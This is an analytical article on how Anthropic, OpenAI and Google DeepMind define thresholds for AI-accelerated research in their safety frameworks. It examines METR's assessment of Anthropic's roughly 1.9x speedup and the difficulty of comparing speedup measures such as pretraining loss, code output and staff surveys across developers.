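A company's pace can also be confused with the capabilities of a particular model. Zinner notes that the day before the filing, Anthropic published its assessment that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, had not met the threshold. The filing and the assessment can both be true, because the filing was about where the company's research was heading. But the difference affects outside review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on policy changes, can request a review of any risk report. Anthropic must also get a review, even if the Trust doesn't request it,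 when a heavily redacted report covers a "highly capable" model. It is unclear from the policy whether this automatic requirement applies when the company's pace has crossed the threshold but none of its existing models has.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is more explicit about whose researchers it means. A model reaches the High level for AI self-improvement if it has the same effect as giving "every OpenAI researcher" a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with those researchers' 2024 baseline. This measures researcher uplift, so a model could meet the threshold even if overall progress had sped up much less. OpenAI requires stronger security at this level.

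OpenAI's Critical level has two indicators. One is an AI agent that is better than any human research scientist. The other is a model that causes "a generational model improvement" in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from o1 to o3. This would take four weeks at the faster pace, which implies about twenty weeks at the 2024 pace.

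OpenAI's framework applies to its own systems, so an OpenAI model has to cause the speedup, although OpenAI did not state whose "model improvement" counts. A rival could improve its models ten times as fast without putting OpenAI over this threshold. If OpenAI reached the Critical level, it would have to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

These definitions come from version 2 of the framework, dated April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new version of the framework was coming. In September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity.

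*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticises the Critical threshold for responding too late. It estimates that about three years' worth of progress could build up before the threshold took effect. That estimate depends on the length of "several months", which OpenAI does not define. At 5x speed, three months would bring 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace, and seven months would bring almost three years' worth. The post also objects that OpenAI hasn't defined a generational improvement and judges for itself whether it has crossed the threshold.

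The post contrasts OpenAI's 5x threshold with Anthropic's 2x. Some of the gap is reasonable, because OpenAI would have to stop development at its threshold and Anthropic would not. A bigger problem is that OpenAI has no threshold on the pace of progress below 5x. A developer could make three years' progress in one year without meeting the Critical level's pace indicator. It would probably have crossed the High level by then, but that would only require better security.

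*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* proposes instead halting when a model succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person two months. METR already measures models this way. A limit on what a model can do doesn't require a baseline pace of progress, but a government adopting it would still have to decide whether one company's model should halt everyone's work.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework combines the two approaches. Its automation level covers a model that could do the work of any team of AI researchers at Google for a comparable cost. Its acceleration level covers a model whose use has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. The framework gives no multiple for this speedup and doesn't specify whose progress counts, so it has the same gap as Anthropic's pace test.

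| Threshold | Whose pace or work | What has to change | Closest rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, March 2025 | "the lab's" | Software progress at 3x the 2020–23 pace | Any-developer |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | "the world's most capable model" | Effective compute growing at 2x the 2018–2024 pace | Frontier trend |
| Anthropic, July 2026, staff test | "our" researchers and engineers | AI able to replace them all | None, as it measures ability |
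| Anthropic, July 2026, pace test | Not stated | Overall progress at 2x both baselines | Any-developer, as Anthropic applies it |
| OpenAI, High | "every OpenAI researcher" | Uplift equal to a skilled assistant each | None, as it measures uplift |
| OpenAI, Critical | OpenAI's models | Overall progress at 5x the 2024 pace | Any-developer |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration level | Not stated | Progress substantially faster than historical rates | Unclear |

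None of these policies uses an average across developers. The ones marked "any-developer" only partly follow that rule, because each company measures itself and takes on duties only when it crosses the threshold itself. The policies also use different multiples, so the same 3x speedup would cross Anthropic's pace threshold but not OpenAI's.

Meta's February 2025 framework and xAI's August 2025 framework set no threshold for the automation or acceleration of AI research. Meta's covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and xAI's covered those dangers and the loss of control over AI systems. If either company had quadrupled its pace of AI research, it would have crossed no threshold of its own. The speedup could have counted under Anthropic's 2025 wording, but only if the company that sped up also had the world's most capable model.

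## What has been measured at one developer, and what across the frontier?

In November 2026 METR published two figures for the recent speedup in AI progress, 1.9x based on Anthropic's models and 1.4x based on models from all developers. Anthropic may have sped up more than the frontier as a whole, but the figures don't establish this because METR did not measure the other developers' speedups.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

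Both figures come from METR's assessment of Anthropic, which ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny reports that the team held about fifteen interviews with employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free in the analysis. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press report by Chan and Huamani (2026), says that donations fund METR's work.

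The data included scores for models that Anthropic had not released. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that because these models had no launch dates, Anthropic gave METR the day on which each became available to most of its employees. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and had no access to them, so it relied on Anthropic's scores.

Anthropic could turn down individual requests. Partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. METR also disclosed a possible conflict of interest: one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

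The biggest limitation is that Anthropic redacted evidence before publication. METR states that the redactions covered a majority of the evidence it had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who serves as its Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Outsiders can examine the benchmark analysis but cannot check much of the rest.

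### How METR arrived at 1.9x

Most of the METR team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The conclusion covers well-specified tasks whose results can be graded. METR added that it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3x or 3x.

The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that AECI scores grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. At the later rate, scores rise as much in 12 months as they previously did in almost 23. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong commenter puts the recent trend on METR's graph at 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15.

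METR's 95% interval runs from 1.5x to 2.8x, but it covers only error in each model's score. A capability index also needs an assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed. A rise from 80% to 90% on a test might be a small gain or a very large one, depending on how hard the remaining questions are. When METR varied this assumption, the estimate ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. This uncertainty grows as models approach full marks, which they increasingly do on Anthropic's benchmarks.

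The estimated speedup also depends on the date chosen for the change in trend. Anthropic ran its own analysis when it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and found that growth had sped up 1.86 times if the trend changed with Claude Opus 4.5, or 4.28 times if it changed with Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 came out only two months before Mythos Preview, so one very good model could produce most of the apparent speedup after that date.

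Anthropic may have made a single jump and then continued at its old pace. Suppose a developer that normally gains 15 points a year gets an extra 8 points from one unusually good model. It gains 23 points that year, a speedup of 1.5x, and 15 points the next year, a speedup of 1.0x. A threshold meant to catch accelerating research should distinguish this one-time gain from a lasting change.

Mowshowitz accepts that a single jump at Mythos Preview could fit the public models alone, but thinks the unreleased models rule this out because they continue along the steeper line. dprkay redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos combined with a slope about 1.6 times the earlier one also fit well. The slope was 1.69 times the earlier one if it changed ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview became available, to allow time for researchers to benefit from it. dprkay guesses that Anthropic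 ran at around 1.5x for much of 2026 and reached 2x only recently.

Brinsa notes that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025. Using that period as the baseline could also make the later increase look larger than it was.

### How much of the speedup came from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

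The interviewees gave different explanations. One researcher said that some experiments had not seemed worth the day or two of setup, and that AI now let people test many more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. According to dprkay, two of the eleven researchers METR quoted mentioned hiring, and one favoured an explanation that appears in the public version only as a "redacted non-AI factor". Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much AI contributed.

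AI was mostly making human researchers faster. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". In informal polls, staff estimated their own speedup at about 12x, but METR treated these estimates as very loose evidence.

### Why the figure falls to 1.4x

METR calculated its 1.4x speedup from a single analysis of models from all developers, not by averaging the speedups at each developer. A frontier-average rule needs a separate speedup for each developer, so the 1.4x figure can't be used directly in one.

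METR offered two possible explanations for the gap between 1.4x and 1.9x. One is that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. If Anthropic is now gaining 29 points a year and its true earlier pace was about 21 points instead of 15, its speedup is 1.4x. The pooled analysis would then have corrected an error in the estimate for Anthropic.

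The other reading is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Benchmark scores would then be a poor way to compare Anthropic's models with its rivals', and 1.9x could be the better estimate of Anthropic's own speedup. Both readings concern how to measure Anthropic, and either could be true even if other developers sped up just as much.

Timing offers another explanation. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* on LessWrong, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, around the introduction of reasoning models. Anthropic's rate did not make a similar jump until late 2025. A baseline from March 2024 to October 2025 therefore includes many months in which OpenAI was already progressing at the faster rate.

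An invented example shows how much this can matter. Two developers each go from 8 points a year to 16, one at the start of September 2024 and the other at the start of October 2025:

| Developer | Average pace, March 2024 to October 2025 | Pace afterwards | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled in September 2024 | 13.5 | 16 | 1.19x |
| Doubled in October 2025 | 8 | 16 | 2.0x |
| Average pace of the two | 10.7 | 16 | 1.49x |

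Both developers have doubled their pace, but the combined figure is about 1.5x. It would be 2x if the baseline had ended before September 2024. METR's pooled result is therefore consistent with several developers having sped up as much as Anthropic, but at different times.

A combined growth rate can also rise when no company's growth has sped up. Todd describes this effect in company revenues in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic became a larger part of the total, combined growth rose from 3.2x in 2024 to 4.7x in 2025 and an annualised 8x in early 2026. A pooled measure of AI progress could show the same effect if, over time, it included more models from a company that had always improved quickly.

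The pooled analysis probably compares Anthropic's unreleased models with only the released models of other companies, because METR had access to Anthropic's records but not its competitors'. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate for Anthropic from about 1.7x to 1.9x. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have unreleased models that are well ahead of their public ones, the pooled estimate of 1.4x may be too low.

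Release dates can distort the result in the other direction. Suppose a developer's internal models gain a steady 15 points a year, and over two years the developer cuts the delay before release from six months to two. The public sees those two years of progress, 30 points, in 20 months, or 18 points a year. That looks like a speedup of 1.2x, though research has gone no faster.

### What the frontier-wide measurements show

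Epoch AI's acceleration tests are better evidence about the whole frontier, because they were designed to study it. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, Epoch AI examined four measures:

- ECI
- METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time
- an index built from several mathematics tests
- an index built from WeirdML, a programming test that limits the number of attempts

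For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight curves, from a single straight line to one that shoots up towards infinity at a fixed date. To see which predicted best, it fitted each curve to the data up to a given point and compared the curve's forecast for the next six months with the actual results. It then added another observation and repeated the test. This penalises a curve that matches past scores closely but forecasts badly.

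On every measure except WeirdML, two straight lines described the data best overall, one for reasoning models and one for earlier models. Reasoning models brought an immediate jump in scores, which then rose two to three times as fast as before. WeirdML scores followed a single straight line, but the data covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change.

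Several upward-bending curves fit the data nearly as well as two straight lines. The difference matters for a threshold because two straight lines mean that progress sped up once and then settled at a new pace, while an upward curve means that it is still speeding up. Epoch AI could show that the frontier had accelerated by April 2026, but it couldn't determine the growth rate.

AI doing AI research probably didn't cause the 2024 speedup. Developers had begun to give models more computing time per question and to use more reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful answers. As nostalgebraist notes, nobody credited the speedup to coding agents, which weren't yet good enough. The frontier trend can therefore double without meeting a threshold that requires AI to be a cause.

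nostalgebraist suspects that the same explanation applies to Anthropic, with large-scale reinforcement learning simply arriving there a year later than at OpenAI. METR's findings leave room for part of this argument, since METR also thought that non-AI factors were important in late 2025. Its finding on training compute doesn't rule the explanation out either, because a developer can adopt a better training method without expanding its compute any faster than before. METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit by October 2026 are largely among the redacted material.

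More data would help to settle this, because a training method that arrived late should raise the pace once, whereas AI that keeps getting better at research should raise it repeatedly. dprkay suggests that Anthropic went from about 1.5x to 2x during 2026, which would favour AI as the cause, but a year of scores with wide error bars is weak evidence.

Like the follower in case (d), Anthropic could speed up without affecting the frontier trend until it took the lead. According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic has now caught up and sets the frontier, as OpenAI did before. If Anthropic stays ahead at its present pace, the frontier trend will steepen about a year after Anthropic's own trend did.

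Other developers may have sped up recently too. Cotra and Denain (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that one measure of OpenAI's base models has improved about seven times faster since early 2026, though that figure can't be compared with a multiple on a capability index. METR's November capability update covers public models from across the field. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research were rising fast and becoming harder to measure. Tests of public models' capabilities can't show how much faster any one company's research has become.

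Benchmark trends also may not reflect real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compared the task lengths that forecasters infer from ECI scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He found that at an 80% success rate, the inferred lengths were 33 times OpenAI's real figure and 41 times Google's.

If tests always overstated the length of tasks that models can handle by the same factor, such as 33, the growth rate and the speedup multiple would still be right. But Naam also found that the gap was widening, since the length of tasks that AI could handle inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. If he is right, benchmark scores may exaggerate recent acceleration, both at Anthropic and across the frontier. However, he mainly criticizes the conversion of index scores into task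 lengths, which METR's 1.9x does not depend on.

### Has Anthropic crossed its 2x threshold?

The published figures fall on both sides of a 2x threshold:

| Figure | Source of the figure | Months of earlier progress made in 12 months | Distance from 2x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4x | All developers' models | 16.8 | 7.2 months short |
| 1.5x | Bottom of the 95% interval for Anthropic | 18.0 | 6 months short |
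| 1.9x | Central estimate for Anthropic | 22.8 | 1.2 months short |
| 2.8x | Top of the 95% interval for Anthropic | 33.6 | 9.6 months past |

At Anthropic's earlier pace of about 15 points a year, the difference between 1.9x and 2x is 1.5 points, while Epoch AI's intervals for single models are about six points wide. Treating METR's interval as a rough probability distribution gives a 37% chance that Anthropic's true multiple is at least 2x. METR's overall judgement of "around twice" is a little higher than the benchmark estimate because it also draws on the redacted evidence.

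The dispute over whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold began before METR's assessment came out, and METR had already criticised the company's evidence. In May, METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have rejected the February report's conclusion of very low risk based on the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. One of its complaints was that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative answer.

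Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that, in the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2x, and that the company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

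METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a 1.97x acceleration. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". This is consistent with METR's view, in its review of the August report, that the July models had plausibly already crossed the threshold.

In early November, Anthropic said in the documents for its planned share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. A few days later, Cotra concluded from METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal opinion, took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

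Cotra argues that progress is about twice as fast as before and that AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic's policy sets a somewhat harder test, because progress must also be twice as fast as it would be now without significant help from AI. METR's guess that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration allows a rough check. Anthropic's pace has risen from 15 to 29 points a year. If AI supplied 80% of that increase, or about 11 points, Anthropic would still be gaining 18 points a year without it. The present pace is 1.6 times that, which is less than the required doubling.

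If AI accounted for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have to gain 40 points a year to meet this part of the test, 2.7 times its earlier pace. If AI accounted for all of it, 30 points would be enough. Cotra could still be right if AI's share is larger than METR guessed and the true pace is slightly faster than AECI indicates. Anthropic redacted the evidence that would help most in deciding this.

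Anthropic can also meet the test by expecting a doubling it has not yet observed. A company already close to 1.9x needs only a modest forecast to expect 2x. If the threshold applied to the whole frontier, Anthropic would have had to forecast its competitors' progress too, including that of models it has never seen.

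## Can speedup figures from different developers be compared?

Speedup figures from different developers mostly can't be compared. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published evidence that they are speeding up, but they measured different things against different baselines. A rule that covers several developers has to account for these differences.

### What the developers publish

Anthropic's figures come from staff surveys, code counts and benchmark scores. In April 2026, the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the safety report that accompanies a new model) reported a productivity gain of about 4x. Four of 18 staff thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher, given three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic later reported the eightfold rise in merged code. METR (2026) reviewed these figures in July and found them hard to interpret, partly because more code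 doesn't lead to a proportional increase in research.

Mowshowitz notes speedup estimates of at least 1.5x and about 1.7x in Anthropic's recent system cards. Anthropic also tracks its models on AECI, which uses Epoch AI's method but has its own scale. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic fits the index to about 300 models, mostly from public data, and to hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few results link the public and internal tests, so nobody can directly compare an AECI score with an ECI score. Anthropic released the scores only as a chart, so *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* uses values read off that chart.

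*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes comparing developers by pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. (Perplexity expresses the same thing on another scale.) The paper reports the loss of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5 on a sample of OpenAI's code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast.

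Chan and colleagues cite Google's figure that AI generates half of the company's new code. This could mean that Google's programmers write as much code as before and total output has doubled, or that they write half as much and total output hasn't changed.

At the end of November, Mowshowitz (2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*) was still urging Anthropic and Google to publish their loss. Anthropic did so on 4 December. Outsiders can follow Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers through benchmark scores for their released models, but these scores reveal little about the pace of research inside the companies.

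| Figure | What it measures | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 4x | Staff productivity, by their own estimate | Work without AI |
| Anthropic, 8x | Merged code per contributor per day | 2021–2024 |
| Anthropic, 1.9x | Points gained per year on AECI | March 2024 to October 2025 |
| OpenAI, 7.1x | Yearly fall in pretraining loss | 2022 to early 2026 |
| Google, 50% | Share of new code that AI generates | No baseline |

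Most of these figures are plain multiples, so they are easy to average by mistake. The mean of OpenAI's 7.1x and Anthropic's 1.9x is 4.5x, far above a 2x threshold. But Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report on a METR research note, reports that OpenAI's loss has broken from its earlier trend while the capability indices have not. METR tentatively attributes the gap to differences in how well models use longer outputs. If OpenAI's recent multiple on ECI were 1.0x, the mean of the two developers would be 1.45x, and a rule based on the average would not be triggered.

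### Why loss is hard to compare

Loss is an attractive shared measure. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that it has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete. But loss depends on the test text and on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into the pieces a model predicts. Suppose two models predict a document equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000 units. If one tokenizer cuts the document into 500 pieces and the other into 400, their losses per piece are 2.0 and 2.5.

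In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published the company's curve in reply to Pachocki. Kaplan warned that each company uses its own data and units, so readers can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026).

A speedup multiple depends only on the shape of a developer's scores over time, which makes comparison easier. If a tokenizer makes every score 25% higher, it raises the present pace and the baseline equally, so the multiple stays the same. A change of tokenizer partway through would still distort it, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's data may not correct for such a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The choice of text also matters, because a developer that has improved mainly at programming will show a bigger speedup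 on code than on novels.

Loss also doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Lorica compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. That 22-point gap is more than a year and a half of progress at the frontier's recent pace of about 14 points a year.

This also helps to explain why OpenAI's multiple is so high. Its loss barely fell for years, so its baseline is tiny. On LessWrong, gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released two years of research results at once, around March 2026. On that account, much of the acceleration is catching up. If OpenAI's loss had fallen by 0.05 a year during the baseline period instead of 0.022, its present pace would give a multiple of 3.1x. A developer whose loss had not fallen at all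 during the baseline period would have an infinite multiple after any later improvement.

### From lines of code to researcher uplift

Could the other figures be converted into a common unit, such as researcher uplift? Kwa's estimate from Anthropic's code output is the most careful attempt. The simplest version is

U = M^β

where U is researcher uplift, M is the multiple by which code output has risen, and β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, this gives Kwa's figure of 2.83x.

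The value of β is a guess based on what seemed reasonable to the people Kwa asked. The same eightfold rise gives an uplift of 1.9x if researchers used to spend 30% of their time coding, and 4.3x if they spent 70%. Two developers could therefore report identical code figures but have very different uplifts.

The formula also assumes that extra code can make up for other research work to a moderate degree. Kwa checked what happens if code is a worse or a better substitute:

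| How well code substitutes for other work | Code written per hour | Time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75x |
| Moderately, as in the formula | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| Well | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |

The uplift hardly changes with how well code substitutes for other research work, because two effects cancel out. If more code is of little use without more of everything else, researchers will shift their time away from coding. Output can then rise eightfold only if AI has made coding enormously faster, which frees a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute for other work, researchers will spend most of their time coding, and a smaller gain per hour is enough to explain the same output.

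This cancellation works only when output has risen about 7.4-fold (e²), which is close to Anthropic's eightfold rise. For a developer whose code output had risen twentyfold, the same equations give an uplift of 3.4x if code is a poor substitute and 6.0x if it is a good one. The conversion is therefore fairly robust for Anthropic in one quarter of 2026, but would be much less robust for a developer with a larger rise.

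Lines of code are not a standard unit either. In an early METR trial, ten programmers added about 1.83 times as many lines (interval 1.22 to 2.57) when they could use AI. If Anthropic's models lengthen code by the same factor, its eightfold rise would shrink to 4.4x. Kwa also assumes that AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, and with both adjustments gets an uplift between 1.84x and 2.08x. Kwa still thinks the true figure was probably about 2.5x, though some colleagues at METR disagree.

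Companies may also count people differently. Anthropic divides its total by everyone who has contributed code in the past twelve months, which can include sales staff who did so only once. A company that counted only engineers would get a different multiple from the same work.

### From doubled progress back to uplift

Cotra works in the opposite direction, starting from METR's finding that Anthropic's overall progress had roughly doubled. If AI caused the whole speedup and training compute kept growing at its old rate, algorithms must have improved more than twice as fast as before. Cotra uses a range of 2x to 3x. The next step treats research labour and experiment compute as equally important:

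pace of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute has not risen above its old trend, labour has to rise by the square of the speedup in algorithms. A speedup of 2x to 3x would therefore require 4x to 9x as much labour, which is Cotra's estimate.

The result is sensitive to the assumption of equal importance. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the post that set out Greenblatt's formula, gives labour an exponent of 0.55 but treats any value from 0.3 to 0.7 as somewhat plausible. For algorithms to improve 2.5 times as fast, researchers would need an uplift of 3.7x if the exponent is 0.7 and 21x if it is 0.3.

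Experiment compute may not have stayed on trend either. Tadepalli argues that faster researchers give Anthropic a strong reason to buy more compute for their experiments, and that counting this growth cuts AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to less than half. Under Cotra's formula, a 2.5x speedup in algorithms requires a 6.25x uplift if experiment compute is on trend, but only a 3.1x uplift if Anthropic has twice as much compute as the old trend predicts.

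Cotra's 10x estimate of the current uplift, which accounts for discoveries getting harder, is close to the 12x that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls. This agreement is only mild support, because reasonable assumptions can produce almost any figure from 3x to 20x. Kwa's lower figure doesn't really conflict with Cotra's, because it covered the second quarter of 2026 and counted only help with coding.

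### Surveys and experiments

Surveys seem to be the easiest way to get the same measure from every developer, but their results can be hard to check. When Anthropic reported a 4x uplift from a survey, it had published almost nothing about the survey, not even the questions. Redwood Research doubted the figure as soon as it appeared. Its best guess at the true uplift, with low confidence, was 1.55x.

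One reason speedup figures are hard to compare is that a "4x" gain can mean different things. It could mean that AI is as useful as having everyone work four times as fast at everything, including meetings. It could also mean that staff would take four times as long to do their current tasks without AI. Staff can report a high figure by this second definition even if much of their current work wasn't worth doing before they had AI.

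The difference is large enough to matter for a threshold. Redwood Research assumes that algorithms account for two-thirds of ordinary progress and training compute for the rest. On that basis, a 4x uplift makes overall progress about 1.75 times as fast, while a 1.55x uplift makes it 1.18 times as fast. Redwood Research and Anthropic also disagreed about how much uplift would double overall progress. Redwood Research estimated 5.3x, while Anthropic thought it would take roughly ten times the uplift it had observed, or about 40x.

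METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median answer was 3x when it asked how much faster AI made their tasks, but between 1.4x and 2x, depending on the question, when it asked how much more valuable their work had become. If one developer asked about speed and another about value, the first could report a speedup up to about twice as large even if their workforces were identical.

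Both answers may be too high. In METR's early-2025 trial, people overestimated the time AI saved them by 40 percentage points on average. In the later survey, METR's staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group, possibly because they knew about the trial's result.

METR criticised Anthropic's February 2026 staff survey for its coarse answer options, small sample and framing, and noted that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. A small sample alone can rule out a useful comparison. Four of 18 respondents (22%) thought Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 48%.

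Experiments don't rely on people's impressions, but they have begun to fail because many programmers don't want to work without AI. METR (2026) paid 57 experienced programmers to work on their own open-source projects and randomly decided which tasks they could do with AI. Many people declined to take part for this reason. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks where AI wasn't allowed. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder.

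The tasks that remained took 18% less time with AI (a 1.22x speedup) for programmers from the earlier trial and 4% less (1.04x) for new recruits. Both confidence intervals include zero effect. METR thinks the true effect was probably larger, because the people and tasks missing from the data were the ones that stood to gain most from AI. Such trials are therefore a poor basis for a threshold. As AI becomes more useful, fewer people will agree to work without it, so the underestimate is likely to be worst at the developers that have sped up most.

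### What this does to each rule

Inconsistent measurement most affects a rule based on an average, because that rule needs the same quantity, measured in the same way, from every developer it covers. A regulator that combined figures from loss, AECI and staff surveys could produce almost any average by choosing which figure to use for each company.

The any-developer rule doesn't add figures together, so it can work even if developers measure speedup in somewhat different ways. But it misses developers that measure nothing, while catching those that measure themselves well. It can also penalise openness. Suppose each measurement has a 5% chance of wrongly showing a crossing. A developer that publishes four independent measurements has a 19% chance of at least one false alarm, compared with 5% for a developer that publishes one. Companies that wanted to avoid a crossing could also understate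 their speedup, which would add to the error.

The leading-developer rule needs only one good speedup measurement, but it also needs a ranking of developers. Anthropic's AECI scores can't provide that ranking because no other developer's internal models are on that scale. The two loss curves can't provide it either, because their heights aren't comparable. Epoch AI's public index can rank released models, but its margins of error made Anthropic and OpenAI hard to separate in mid-2026.

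A frontier-trend rule avoids most of these problems because it requires only one outside index. However, it relies on released models, so a regulator would see a speedup only when its results reached the public.

### One method for every developer

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics that developers, governments and outside researchers could track, including staff surveys, researchers' use of time, headcount, the division of compute between activities, and the share of research spending that goes on compute. They advise using several together because no single metric tracks automation perfectly.

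The metric closest to a speedup threshold is compute efficiency, the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Each developer could report it in the same form. If one developer used to halve the compute it needed each year and now cuts it to a quarter, its algorithms are improving twice as fast. If another used to cut it to a third and now cuts it to a ninth, its pace has also doubled. A regulator could validly average these two multiples, but they would cover only algorithms, and some companies might have to train extra models to produce them.

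Chan and colleagues also suggest that governments collect sensitive metrics confidentially, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Totals would be enough to apply a rule based on the average, but not one that any single developer can trigger. In case (a), a regulator that received only the mean of 1.76x could not identify the developer at 4.0x.

Loss could also become more comparable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily create one dataset for testing every frontier developer. Scoring models per character of text instead of per token would remove the tokenizer problem. Larsen and colleagues still want auditors to inspect the training data and methods, because a very capable model can have terrible loss. In their extreme example, a model that never produces the letter Z would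 have infinite perplexity on ordinary text.

The most direct remedy is for one assessor to use the same method at every developer. Redwood Research wants a third party to survey or interview staff at all the AI companies, and METR would like to repeat its own survey inside them. METR recommends asking about value instead of speed, and asking managers or productivity researchers, who may judge more accurately than people assessing themselves.

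A full assessment like METR's at Anthropic would give better evidence and require only modest labour. METR's took two and a half people eleven weeks. A team that size would need more than a year to assess five developers in turn, and its first result would be out of date by the end, but about 13 people could assess all five at once. The assessor would also need the same access and freedom to publish at each company, because the public could not compare five reports if each had different evidence redacted.

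### When a developer reports nothing

Even with a good shared method, it's unclear what to assume about a developer that doesn't take part. For example, three developers might report 1.9x, 1.7x and 1.5x against a threshold of 2x, while two others report nothing.

| Assumption about the two silent developers | Mean | Does the any-developer rule fire? |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 1.70x | No |
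| Count them as 1.0x | 1.42x | No |
| Count them as the highest reported figure, 1.9x | 1.78x | No |
| Count them as having reached 2.0x | 1.82x | Yes |

Counting a developer that reports no figure as 1.0x is the worst option, because it treats missing evidence as evidence that nothing has changed. Anthropic did something similar on a small scale when it counted a missing survey response as a negative one. Leaving out developers that don't report is less misleading, but a company at 3x could avoid triggering the any-developer rule by reporting nothing. Using the highest reported figure has the same flaw whenever the company with the largest speedup doesn't report.

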